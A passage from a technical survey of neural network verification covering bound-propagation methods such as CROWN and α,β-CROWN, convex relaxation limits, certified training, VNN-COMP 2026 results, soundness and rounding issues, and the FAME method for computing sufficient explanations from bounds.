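| Symbolic intervals | 0 to 4 | 6 to 16 | n²dL |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | 6 to 16 | n²pL |
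| DeepPoly, CROWN | 0 to 3 | 6 to 16 | n³L² |
| Triangles with linear programming | 0 to 3 | 6 to 16 | two linear programs per neuron |

All these methods run in polynomial time, while exact solving takes exponential time in the worst case, but their speeds still differ a great deal in practice. DeepPoly repeats its backward substitution for every neuron, so on six layers of 50 neurons it does roughly 300 times as much work as plain intervals. All the methods except plain intervals are exact for f, because f has no unstable ReLUs in the region.

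### Better slopes and case splits

Bounds can sometimes be improved without splitting. For an unstable ReLU, the line h ≥ αz is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1, so DeepPoly's choice between 0 and 1 is unnecessarily narrow. Suppose the property is that g is never less than x. The lower lines give

g − x ≥ α₁(x + y) + α₂(x − y) − x.

If both slopes are 0, the right side is −x, which can be as low as −1. The right side can also reach −1 with the other combinations of 0 and 1. If both slopes are 1/2, the right side is 0 and the property follows.

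α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain. It adjusts all the slopes together, and each step costs about as much as another CROWN computation. Every intermediate result is a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

Better slopes do not help with the property that g is at most 2. Only the upper lines matter here, and those have no free slope. The verifier needs branch and bound:

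1. It splits on ReLU(x + y). If this ReLU is inactive, only ReLU(x − y) remains, which is at most 2. This case needs no further split.
2. If ReLU(x + y) is active, the bound is x + y + (x − y)/2 + 1, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). The verifier splits again, on ReLU(x − y).
3. If both ReLUs are active, g is 2x. If only ReLU(x + y) is active, g is x + y. Neither exceeds 2.

The proof ends with three cases rather than the exact solution's four triangles because the bound settled the inactive case early. In larger networks, such early decisions let a verifier skip most of the possible patterns.

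A split also restricts the inputs, and a bound computed over the original region ignores this. Consider again the property that g is at least x, in the case where only ReLU(x + y) is active. There g − x = y, which can be −1 in the square of possible inputs. But in this case x + y ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0, so y cannot be negative. β-CROWN uses the two conditions by subtracting non-negative multiples of them:

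y ≥ y − β₁(x + y) − β₂(y − x).

With β₁ = β₂ = 1/2, the right side is 0. β-CROWN uses gradient methods to search for good values of β and the slopes α together, so it does not have to solve a linear program for each case.

The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors. The software can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one batch. The combined verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs α-CROWN first and starts splitting only if the bounds fail to prove the property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) classifies verifiers by their use of reachability (pushing sets through the layers), optimisation and search, all of which α,β-CROWN combines.

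### Why exponential cost returns

The number of cases a verifier needs depends on how loose its bounds are compared with the margin by which the property holds. Suppose a network adds 20 copies of g, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 40, but the triangle bound is 60. Splitting one copy into its three cases lowers the bound by 1.

- To prove that the sum is at most 60, the verifier needs no splits.
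- To prove that it is at most 50, it has to resolve 10 copies in every branch, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 cases.
- To prove that it is at most 40, it has to resolve all 20 copies, which gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion cases.

A person would bound each copy of g separately and finish at once. Plain branch and bound doesn't use this shortcut, and trained networks usually don't have one because their neurons share inputs. All three proofs use the same network and bounding method, so the amount of computation rises only because the limit moves closer to the true maximum.

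The same effect makes the late queries of an explanation algorithm hard, because each freed feature usually loosens the bounds and reduces the smallest margin.

### Errors that grow with depth

Each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before it, so errors accumulate. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer that computes their sum and their difference. Adding the sum and the difference gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it treats them as independent. If a network repeats this layer, the interval is twice as wide as it should be after two layers, four times after four layers and 1,024 times after 20. The layers contain no ReLU, so the entire error comes from ignoring dependencies between values.

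Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured the effect on MNIST networks with layers of 256 neurons. They replaced some of CROWN's bounds on hidden neurons with intervals so they could divide the work between two graphics processors. With two layers, the final lower bounds differed from CROWN's usual ones by less than one ten-millionth. The largest difference was 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six. The bounds remained sound, but a lower bound that is too low by hundreds cannot prove that a margin is positive.

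CROWN avoids much of this by expressing its bounds in terms of the original inputs, but it still loses accuracy at every unstable ReLU. Its lines for one layer also depend on the bounds for earlier layers, so a loose early bound makes later triangles looser.

### The barrier for single-neuron relaxations

All the methods from intervals to CROWN treat each ReLU separately, and none can give better bounds than the triangle. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked whether better algorithms of this kind could come close to exact verification. They computed the best bounds that triangles allow by solving linear programs for every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

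The next table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some change within the radius. A mixed-integer solver with a time limit of one hour found a range containing the true value. The last two columns show the smallest upper bounds that could be proved using triangles, one with linear programs and the other with a faster approximation.

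| Training | Radius | Ordinary test error | Robust error, from solver | Best limit from triangles | Limit from fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.1% | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.3% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 4.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| For provable robustness | 0.3 | 39.2% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

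For the adversarially trained network, at least 27% of the test images are robust but no method based on triangles can prove it. The linear programs improved on the fast method by about 10 percentage points, much less than the remaining gap. Salman and colleagues also proved that a different family of methods, based on the dual of the optimisation problem, has the same limit. Faster or better single-neuron bounds could therefore close only part of the gap.

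The barrier concerns relaxations that use only a ReLU's total input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by considering the separate values that make up z, and reports that a fast algorithm based on this idea proved more than the best possible method using triangles. In the two-neuron network, for example, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x + y) is at most 1 + y and ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. These limits add up to exactly 2, without any splitting.

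### Relaxations that cover several neurons

Other methods compute one convex set for several neurons together, which can give tighter bounds. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) and later work by some of the same researchers examine which functions can be written as ReLU networks that a given relaxation bounds exactly. Triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1. For the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for example, they give an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1. A joint relaxation that includes the stable neuron carrying x₂ gives exactly 1.

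Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations also do not always give exact bounds, even with the tightest convex set for each whole layer. In their example, a layer's two outputs can take the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them, so it has to include (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the outputs u₁ and u₂. The true minimum is 1, but the relaxation has to allow 0, the value at (1, 1).

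Scaling up the last layer makes this error as large as desired. Mao and colleagues show that the problem persists even if one convex set covers several layers at once, as long as it covers at most a fixed fraction, below 100%, of the network's depth. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The hardness results for exact verification limit what a verifier can do in polynomial time. Mao and colleagues' theorem applies even to a verifier with unlimited time for each layer, which could find the tightest convex set for a large layer even if that takes exponential time. A complete verifier cannot rely on convex sets alone and also has to split the problem into cases or change the network.

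Multi-neuron relaxations can still reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues proved that branch and bound with the tightest relaxation of each layer never needs more cases than with single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. Each case takes longer to bound, so fewer cases do not always mean a faster proof. Mao and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

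### Training networks for tight bounds

Developers can also train a network to be easier to bound. Ordinary training reduces the error on each training image, while certified training computes bounds over a region around each image and reduces the largest error those bounds allow. This penalises both real vulnerabilities and loose bounds, and tends to produce networks with fewer unstable ReLUs.

Salman and colleagues' results show the benefit of training for provable robustness. For a network trained this way at a radius of 0.1, the best bound from the triangle relaxation was within three percentage points of the true robust error, and the exact solver also finished within its time limit. For the adversarially trained network, the solver left the robust error uncertain by 18 percentage points after an hour per image.

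Certified training also makes larger networks practical to verify. DeepZ proved that an MNIST network trained this way, with 88,500 hidden units, keeps its label within a radius of 0.1 for 97% of the tested images, taking 133 seconds per image on average. On a smaller network with about 35,000 hidden units, it took 5 seconds at the same radius, but the share of images it verified fell from 97% to 79% at a radius of 0.2 and to 37% at 0.3.

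Certified training reduces accuracy. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, it roughly doubled the ordinary test error at a radius of 0.1, from 2.1% to 4.1%. The error rose to 15.7% at a radius of 0.2, 39.2% at 0.3 and 68.0% at 0.4. The experiments used small networks and an early training method, so the figures do not show what is possible today, but they do show that the loss of accuracy depends strongly on the radius for which the network has to be provably robust.

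Looser bounds sometimes produce better networks. Salman and colleagues point to work in which training with plain intervals, usually the loosest method, achieved the best provable accuracy of its time. Training can adapt the weights until even crude bounds are accurate. The expressivity results suggest one reason this adaptation may reduce accuracy. If a relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any network that computes a function, training for tight bounds pushes the network away from that function. Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may reduce this restriction, since every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network that these relaxations bound exactly. Their proof constructs that network from known bounds, so it doesn't provide a training method.

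Certified training is an option only before a network goes into use. Retraining an existing classifier to get faster proofs produces a different classifier, and an explanation of the new classifier's decisions does not explain the original's.

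## How large a network current verifiers can handle

The most systematic measurements come from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. In July 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. It answered every query about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the queries about two vision transformers, which are image classifiers of a different design and have fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

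### Rules and results of the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each team chose one of three rented servers of equal cost, and ten teams chose the one with 32 virtual processor cores and a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. A benchmark is a set of related queries whose time limits normally add up to at most six hours. The limit is 20 seconds for a query about a sentence classifier and averages 20 minutes for a query about the largest image classifier.

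Tools earn no extra points for speed within the time limit. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

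α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, with 1,567 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen and colleagues report. The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the scores do not measure progress. The ACAS Xu queries do allow a comparison over a longer period. Three tools answered all 186 of them within 116 seconds each, including the ones on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017.

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks.

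| Networks | Parameters | Varying inputs | Limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
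| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the residual network and transformer benchmarks, removed the queries that plain CROWN could prove. A random sample of images would therefore contain more easy queries, so the shares above do not describe ordinary images.

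Another entrant, SuperSimple, does no case splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The difference indicates how much case splitting contributes, although hardware may explain part of it because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

### Why parameter counts mislead

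VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, and about 103 million of them are the weights of a single layer with 4,096 neurons. These weights take up most of the network's storage but add only 4,096 ReLUs that a verifier might need to split.

The queries also range from those that let a single pixel vary to those that let all 150,528 colour values vary. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from only a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, so a single pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's roughly 3.2 million neurons. The effect spreads in later layers, but a small change to one pixel leaves most ReLUs stable. A proof for such a query is therefore weak evidence that the verifier can handle larger changes to the whole image.

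The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools answered every query. One of the five, SobolBox, only samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, which works well in two dimensions.

A benchmark about the stability of a drone controller is at the other extreme, with 275 parameters and six inputs. Its queries cover ring-shaped regions instead of small boxes around one input. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, proving 68 properties and finding 12 counterexamples. No other tool proved any property within the time limit of about half a minute.

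### What makes a query hard

**Unstable ReLUs.** A benchmark called Relusplitter tests their effect directly by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's input z always lies between 5 and 11, its output is simply z. The expression

8 + ReLU(z − 8) − ReLU(8 − z)

also equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries, which include some about the original networks. PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52.

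The size of network a verifier can handle depends on the number of inputs and the size of the region. With few inputs, a verifier can cut the region into small boxes, as ReluVal does, but with thousands it has to rely on splitting ReLUs, unless the region is so small that few of them are unstable. In one benchmark, where a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 input values.

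**Nonlinearity.** The binarised traffic-sign networks use the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can change its output by 2. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples for these networks, but no tool proved any property. But unusual functions do not always prevent proofs. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 queries on a power-grid benchmark with sigmoids, sines and cosines.

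Ladner and colleagues also report measurements on six convolutional networks produced by recent certified training. For each network, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label cannot change.

| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
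|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Timeouts became rarer when the radius increased from 2/255 to 8/255, even though the region was larger, because each network was trained for its own radius. Training for the larger radius probably reduces timeouts by leaving fewer unstable ReLUs. It also lowers ordinary accuracy by over 26 percentage points.

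At 2/255, the wide network was more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy was almost six points lower. Timeouts rose by nearly eight points, which could account for the difference. Some of the images that timed out may be robust, in which case the measured robustness depends on the verifier's speed. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, calls complete verification a major bottleneck for progress in certified training.

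### Memory

A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. CROWN has to store the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds, and standard implementations keep both on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to divide this data between two processors.

In tensor parallelism, each of two processors holds half of a weight matrix and does half of the multiplication. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested this on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take about 4 GB. Peak memory per processor fell from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. The competition's graphics processors have less than 26.8 GB of memory.

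The saving reduces accuracy in deeper networks. Accurate bounds on the hidden neurons would require the processors to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for those neurons instead. These caused the errors described above, which ranged from about 2.5 in a four-layer network to 792 in a six-layer one.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half of every weight matrix, collects the other half just before processing that layer, and deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% for networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, but the saving was negligible for layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer.

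Neither technique removes the main bottleneck once the verifier starts splitting cases. α,β-CROWN then stores its adjustable slopes, the α values, separately for each ReLU in each case. The arrays that hold them, called alpha tensors, can be far larger than the network:

- An MNIST network with about 1.5 MB of weights needed about 1.5 GB for slopes when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at once. Dividing the weights between two processors slightly increased the peak, from 1,537 to 1,541 MB on each.
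- A residual network for CIFAR-100 had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes.
- A vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights reached a peak of 1,020 MB.

Processing 512 cases at once instead of 4,096 reduced peak memory for the MNIST network to 212 MB, but a verifier then needs more rounds to process the same number of cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the alpha tensors between processors as the next step. They tested only two processors and expect smaller gains from each additional one, because fully sharded storage does not divide the coefficients of the linear bounds.

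### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, divide the input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from the other tokens. To compute the weights, the network multiplies pairs of vectors that both depend on the input, which gives a list of scores. It then applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

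These operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. One split makes each half of a ReLU exactly linear, but splitting the ranges of two varying numbers only shrinks the error in bounding their product, which never becomes exactly linear.

Softmax also creates a dependency problem. Suppose a token averages two values that are both exactly 10, with weights w and 1 − w, where w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The result is always 10, but interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent and gives a range from 8 to 12. A transformer contains many such averages, and each layer passes its errors on to the next.

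The competition's vision transformers are small for this reason. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation layers with a different kind. The properties to be proved allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

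A fifth tool, ACT, reported proving all 200, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark contains hardly any properties with counterexamples, because its designers removed those for which an attack found one. A tool that wrongly reported every property as proved would probably lose no points. On CIFAR-100, where the networks use ordinary ReLUs, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

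Even the solved queries are slow when an explanation requires many of them. Testing each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image once, at up to 100 seconds per query, could take 28 hours. More than a third of the competition's queries remained unsolved after 100 seconds.

### Language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the largest model. It applies a verification method to BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million. For GPT-2, the property to verify is that the most likely next token stays the same. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the top token must score higher than 50,256 others, compared with nine for an MNIST digit. The method starts from derivatives of the outputs, which are intractable to compute for every token in the vocabulary.

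The results are weaker than proofs in the sense used here because the method depends on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, random samples and attacks exposed some false guarantees. With a multiplier of 2, they exposed none in 450 tests, but the share of cases verified at one radius fell from 54% to 40%. Passing these tests makes the guarantees more credible but does not rule out a counterexample that the attacks missed. The region for BERT-tiny also consists of small changes to the vectors that represent the words, so it might not contain any other sentence.

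Another approach is to verify a small network that works alongside a language model, such as the competition's two sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. Researchers generate variants of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains the variants' numbers, and check whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box.

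α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover the classifier but not the language model that produces its inputs. A new variant of the sentence could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. Such a classifier could still be useful as a filter with known behaviour.

Other work focuses on transformers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) presents a method meant to produce more precise bounds, and NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT, an abstract domain for large GPT models.

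Current language models are far larger than the networks verifiers can handle. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights its developer published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. That is more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-2 and about nine million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, but large language models are also harder because they have many more layers, wider layers and longer inputs, and because their developers do not train them for tight bounds.

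### How far to trust a "verified" result

Verifiers can contain bugs. Competition results are only a partial check, because the organisers can usually recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox reports a property as true when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. The 2026 competition credited it with 204 proved properties, although it had not proved them. Most were probably true, since other tools proved many of the same properties. NNV and its successor n2v also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

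Two benchmarks test correctness more directly. One translates 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as the hardness proofs do. The 100 formulas have up to 100 variables each, and half are satisfiable. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly.

The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025 every property in it was false, so any reported proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 version has 60 queries and also includes true properties. Five tools each proved 14 of the true properties. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. PyRAT left the rest unanswered, as a sound verifier should when it can find neither a proof nor a counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one penalty on this benchmark and NeuralSAT received eight.

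The organisers impose penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs. A tool called Agate received 955 penalties, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94 and would have placed third without them.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct algorithm can give a wrong answer because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction comes first. Different processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different outputs for the same input.

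Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting violations within one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for NNV, while α,β-CROWN had none under either scoring.

The 2026 rules distinguish two kinds of counterexample, both of which need an input exactly within the region. If the output clearly violates the property when the organisers run the network, the counterexample also refutes any proof that another tool reported. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but tools that reported a proof keep theirs.

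Two tools can thus give opposite answers to the same query and both earn full points, and this evidently happened. In a benchmark with 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so each contradicted at least one of α,β-CROWN's reported proofs. None of the three tools lost points.

Such borderline cases show that a proof about an ideal network differs from a proof about the program users run. Most verification algorithms reason about the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers, while the program rounds. The verifier's own rounding is a separate problem. ReluVal deals with it by rounding outward, and PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for it when it runs on an ordinary processor. Neither precaution guarantees that another machine will compute the same outputs as the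 ideal network, so a property that holds by a comfortable margin is much safer than one that barely holds.

If a verifier reports a false counterexample, the explanation keeps an unnecessary feature, but a false proof frees a feature that can change the output, so the explanation may no longer be sufficient. Most users have to trust that a proof is correct. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to output their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them.

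## Computing explanations from bounds and from smaller networks

Exact solvers take too long to answer hundreds of queries unless the network is small. Several methods therefore compute explanations from fast bounds, or from a smaller network in place of the original. These methods usually give up minimality, but their explanations are still sufficient because they free a feature only when sound bounds prove that doing so cannot violate the property.

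### How loose bounds enlarge an explanation

In the steering-angle network f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), with input (4, 1) and a limit of 9, plain intervals are too loose to free x, as noted above. They cannot free y either, because with x fixed at 4 they give a range of 2 to 18, which exceeds the limit. The explanation therefore grows from {y} to {x, y}, the whole input. Symbolic intervals are exact here and give the smaller explanation {y}.

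Boumazouza and colleagues call a set like {x, y} an abstract minimal explanation. It is sufficient for the real network but minimal only relative to the bounds, which cannot prove that either feature may vary. With a limit of 10 instead of 9, intervals would have been accurate enough to prove that x may vary. Loose bounds therefore enlarge an explanation only when their error exceeds the margin by which the property holds.

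### Freeing a set of features with one bound

The deletion algorithm and VeriX+ use only the verifier's yes-or-no answers. Boumazouza and colleagues' method FAME also uses the linear bounds behind those answers. For each rival class, CROWN provides a linear function of the inputs that is never smaller than the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. FAME evaluates this function at the original input to get a guaranteed margin. It then calculates the most margin each feature can use up, which is the feature's weight times the furthest it can move in the direction that raises the function. Several features can vary together if these amounts add up to no more than the margin.

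In the steering-angle network, the linear bound is x + 2y. At (4, 1) it equals 6, so the margin to the limit of 9 is 3. x can rise by 2 with weight 1, which adds 2 to the bound, while y can rise by 4 with weight 2, which adds 8. FAME therefore frees x and keeps y, and it needs only one bound computation to decide both.

With a limit of 15, the margin is 9. Each feature's contribution fits within that margin, but together they contribute 10. Two separate queries would prove that x may vary alone and that y may vary alone, but freeing both would be a mistake because f reaches 16 at (6, 5). A program therefore cannot test features separately in parallel and free all those that pass.

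Features can safely be *kept* in parallel, however, because freeing more features never invalidates a counterexample.

### Choosing the set as a knapsack problem

FAME tries to free as many features as possible. Let cᵢⱼ be the contribution of feature j to the bound for rival class i, and let mᵢ be the margin over that class. The task is to find the largest set A such that

for every rival class i: the sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A is at most mᵢ.

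This is a knapsack problem, in which the features are the items to pack and the margin over each rival class is a weight limit. With only one rival, it is optimal to pack the features in order of increasing contribution until the next one no longer fits. With several rivals the problem is NP-hard, since a feature that uses little of one margin may use much of another.

FAME therefore picks features greedily. For each feature, it calculates what share of each margin the feature would use and takes the largest share. It then picks the feature whose largest share is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with margins of 10 and 20.

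| Feature | Contribution for rival 1 (margin 10) | Contribution for rival 2 (margin 20) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The rule frees feature 3 first and then feature 1. It cannot also free feature 2, because the contributions for rival 1 would then add up to 12, which exceeds the margin. That total is the same in any order, so no other choice can free more than two features.

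On four image classifiers, the greedy rule was about ten times as fast as an exact mixed-integer solver in a single round. Its explanations were larger on average, by at most about nine features. An error in this step cannot make an explanation insufficient, because FAME checks the margins for whatever set the rule selects.

### Shrinking the region to tighten the bounds

The linear bounds must hold for all values the freed features can take, but FAME has to compute them before it has chosen which features to free. Bounds computed with every pixel varying are valid for any choice, but they may be so loose that they leave no margin even at the original input, in which case FAME cannot free any features.

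The two-neuron network g(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) shows the problem. Suppose the input is (0, 0), both features can vary between −1 and 1, and the property is that g is at most 1.9. At the input, g is 0, but the linear upper bound for the full square is x + 2, which is 2 at the input and already exceeds 1.9.

FAME instead computes bounds for a region in which any features may change from their original values, but at most m at once. With m = 1, both ReLU inputs range only from −1 to 1, and the upper bound falls to x + 1. The margin at the input is now 0.9. Since y contributes 0 and x contributes 1, FAME frees y and keeps x. This is correct because g never exceeds 1 when x stays at 0.

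For larger networks, FAME tries every value of m, from 1 up to the number of features still fixed, and frees the largest batch it finds. It then computes new bounds for a region in which the freed features and at most m others may vary, and repeats until no further batch fits. Finally, it tests the remaining features one at a time with CROWN. FAME recalculates the contributions in every round, whereas VeriX+ uses an order chosen at the start.

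### Sizes, run times and the gap to a minimal explanation

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on two small networks for MNIST and two for traffic signs, with radii of 0.05 and 0.01. The last column of the table shows the results after an added exact step. In this step, a quick attack first looks for counterexamples that show which features must stay, and VeriX+ with the solver Marabou then tries to free the others.

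| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME with exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

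The averages leave out images whose label cannot change within the region, so they are not directly comparable with the VeriX+ figures given earlier.

On three of the four networks, FAME's explanations were smaller than those of VeriX+, although FAME uses weaker bounds. This is possible because a minimal explanation can be far from the smallest one, and FAME chooses better features to free. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME's explanations are consistently smaller, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network they were larger by about 20 features. On that network, a single round of FAME left 243 features, fewer than the repeated procedure left, even though additional rounds should only free more. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain this result.

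The exact step shows how much FAME loses by relying on bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average "distance to minimality" of 44 features for the fully connected MNIST network and 104 for the convolutional one. These figures match the number of features left for the solver to examine, but the solver freed very few of them, shrinking the explanations by less than one feature on the first network and about nine on the second. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, the exact step took over two minutes and freed nothing. CROWN's bounds seem to have missed few features that could be freed on these small networks, although solver timeouts could hide some.

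A minimal explanation may still be much larger than the smallest one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that for n features and any ε > 0, approximating the smallest size within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) is as hard as the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the square root of n is 28. A fast method can find small explanations in practice, but it probably cannot guarantee that they are close to the smallest possible size on every network.

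FAME also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network. At a radius of 2/255, one round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds with shrinking regions freed 476 pixels (46%) and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

Boumazouza and colleagues also report that the full procedure, including the final tests of single pixels, freed 241 pixels on average. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages conflict unless they cover different images. The average explanation contains 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which figure is right. It is sufficient either way, but no one has used an exact solver to check how many of those pixels are necessary. FaVeX has explained decisions of a network with many more ReLUs,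 and it marks which pixels have a counterexample.

### Explaining a smaller network first

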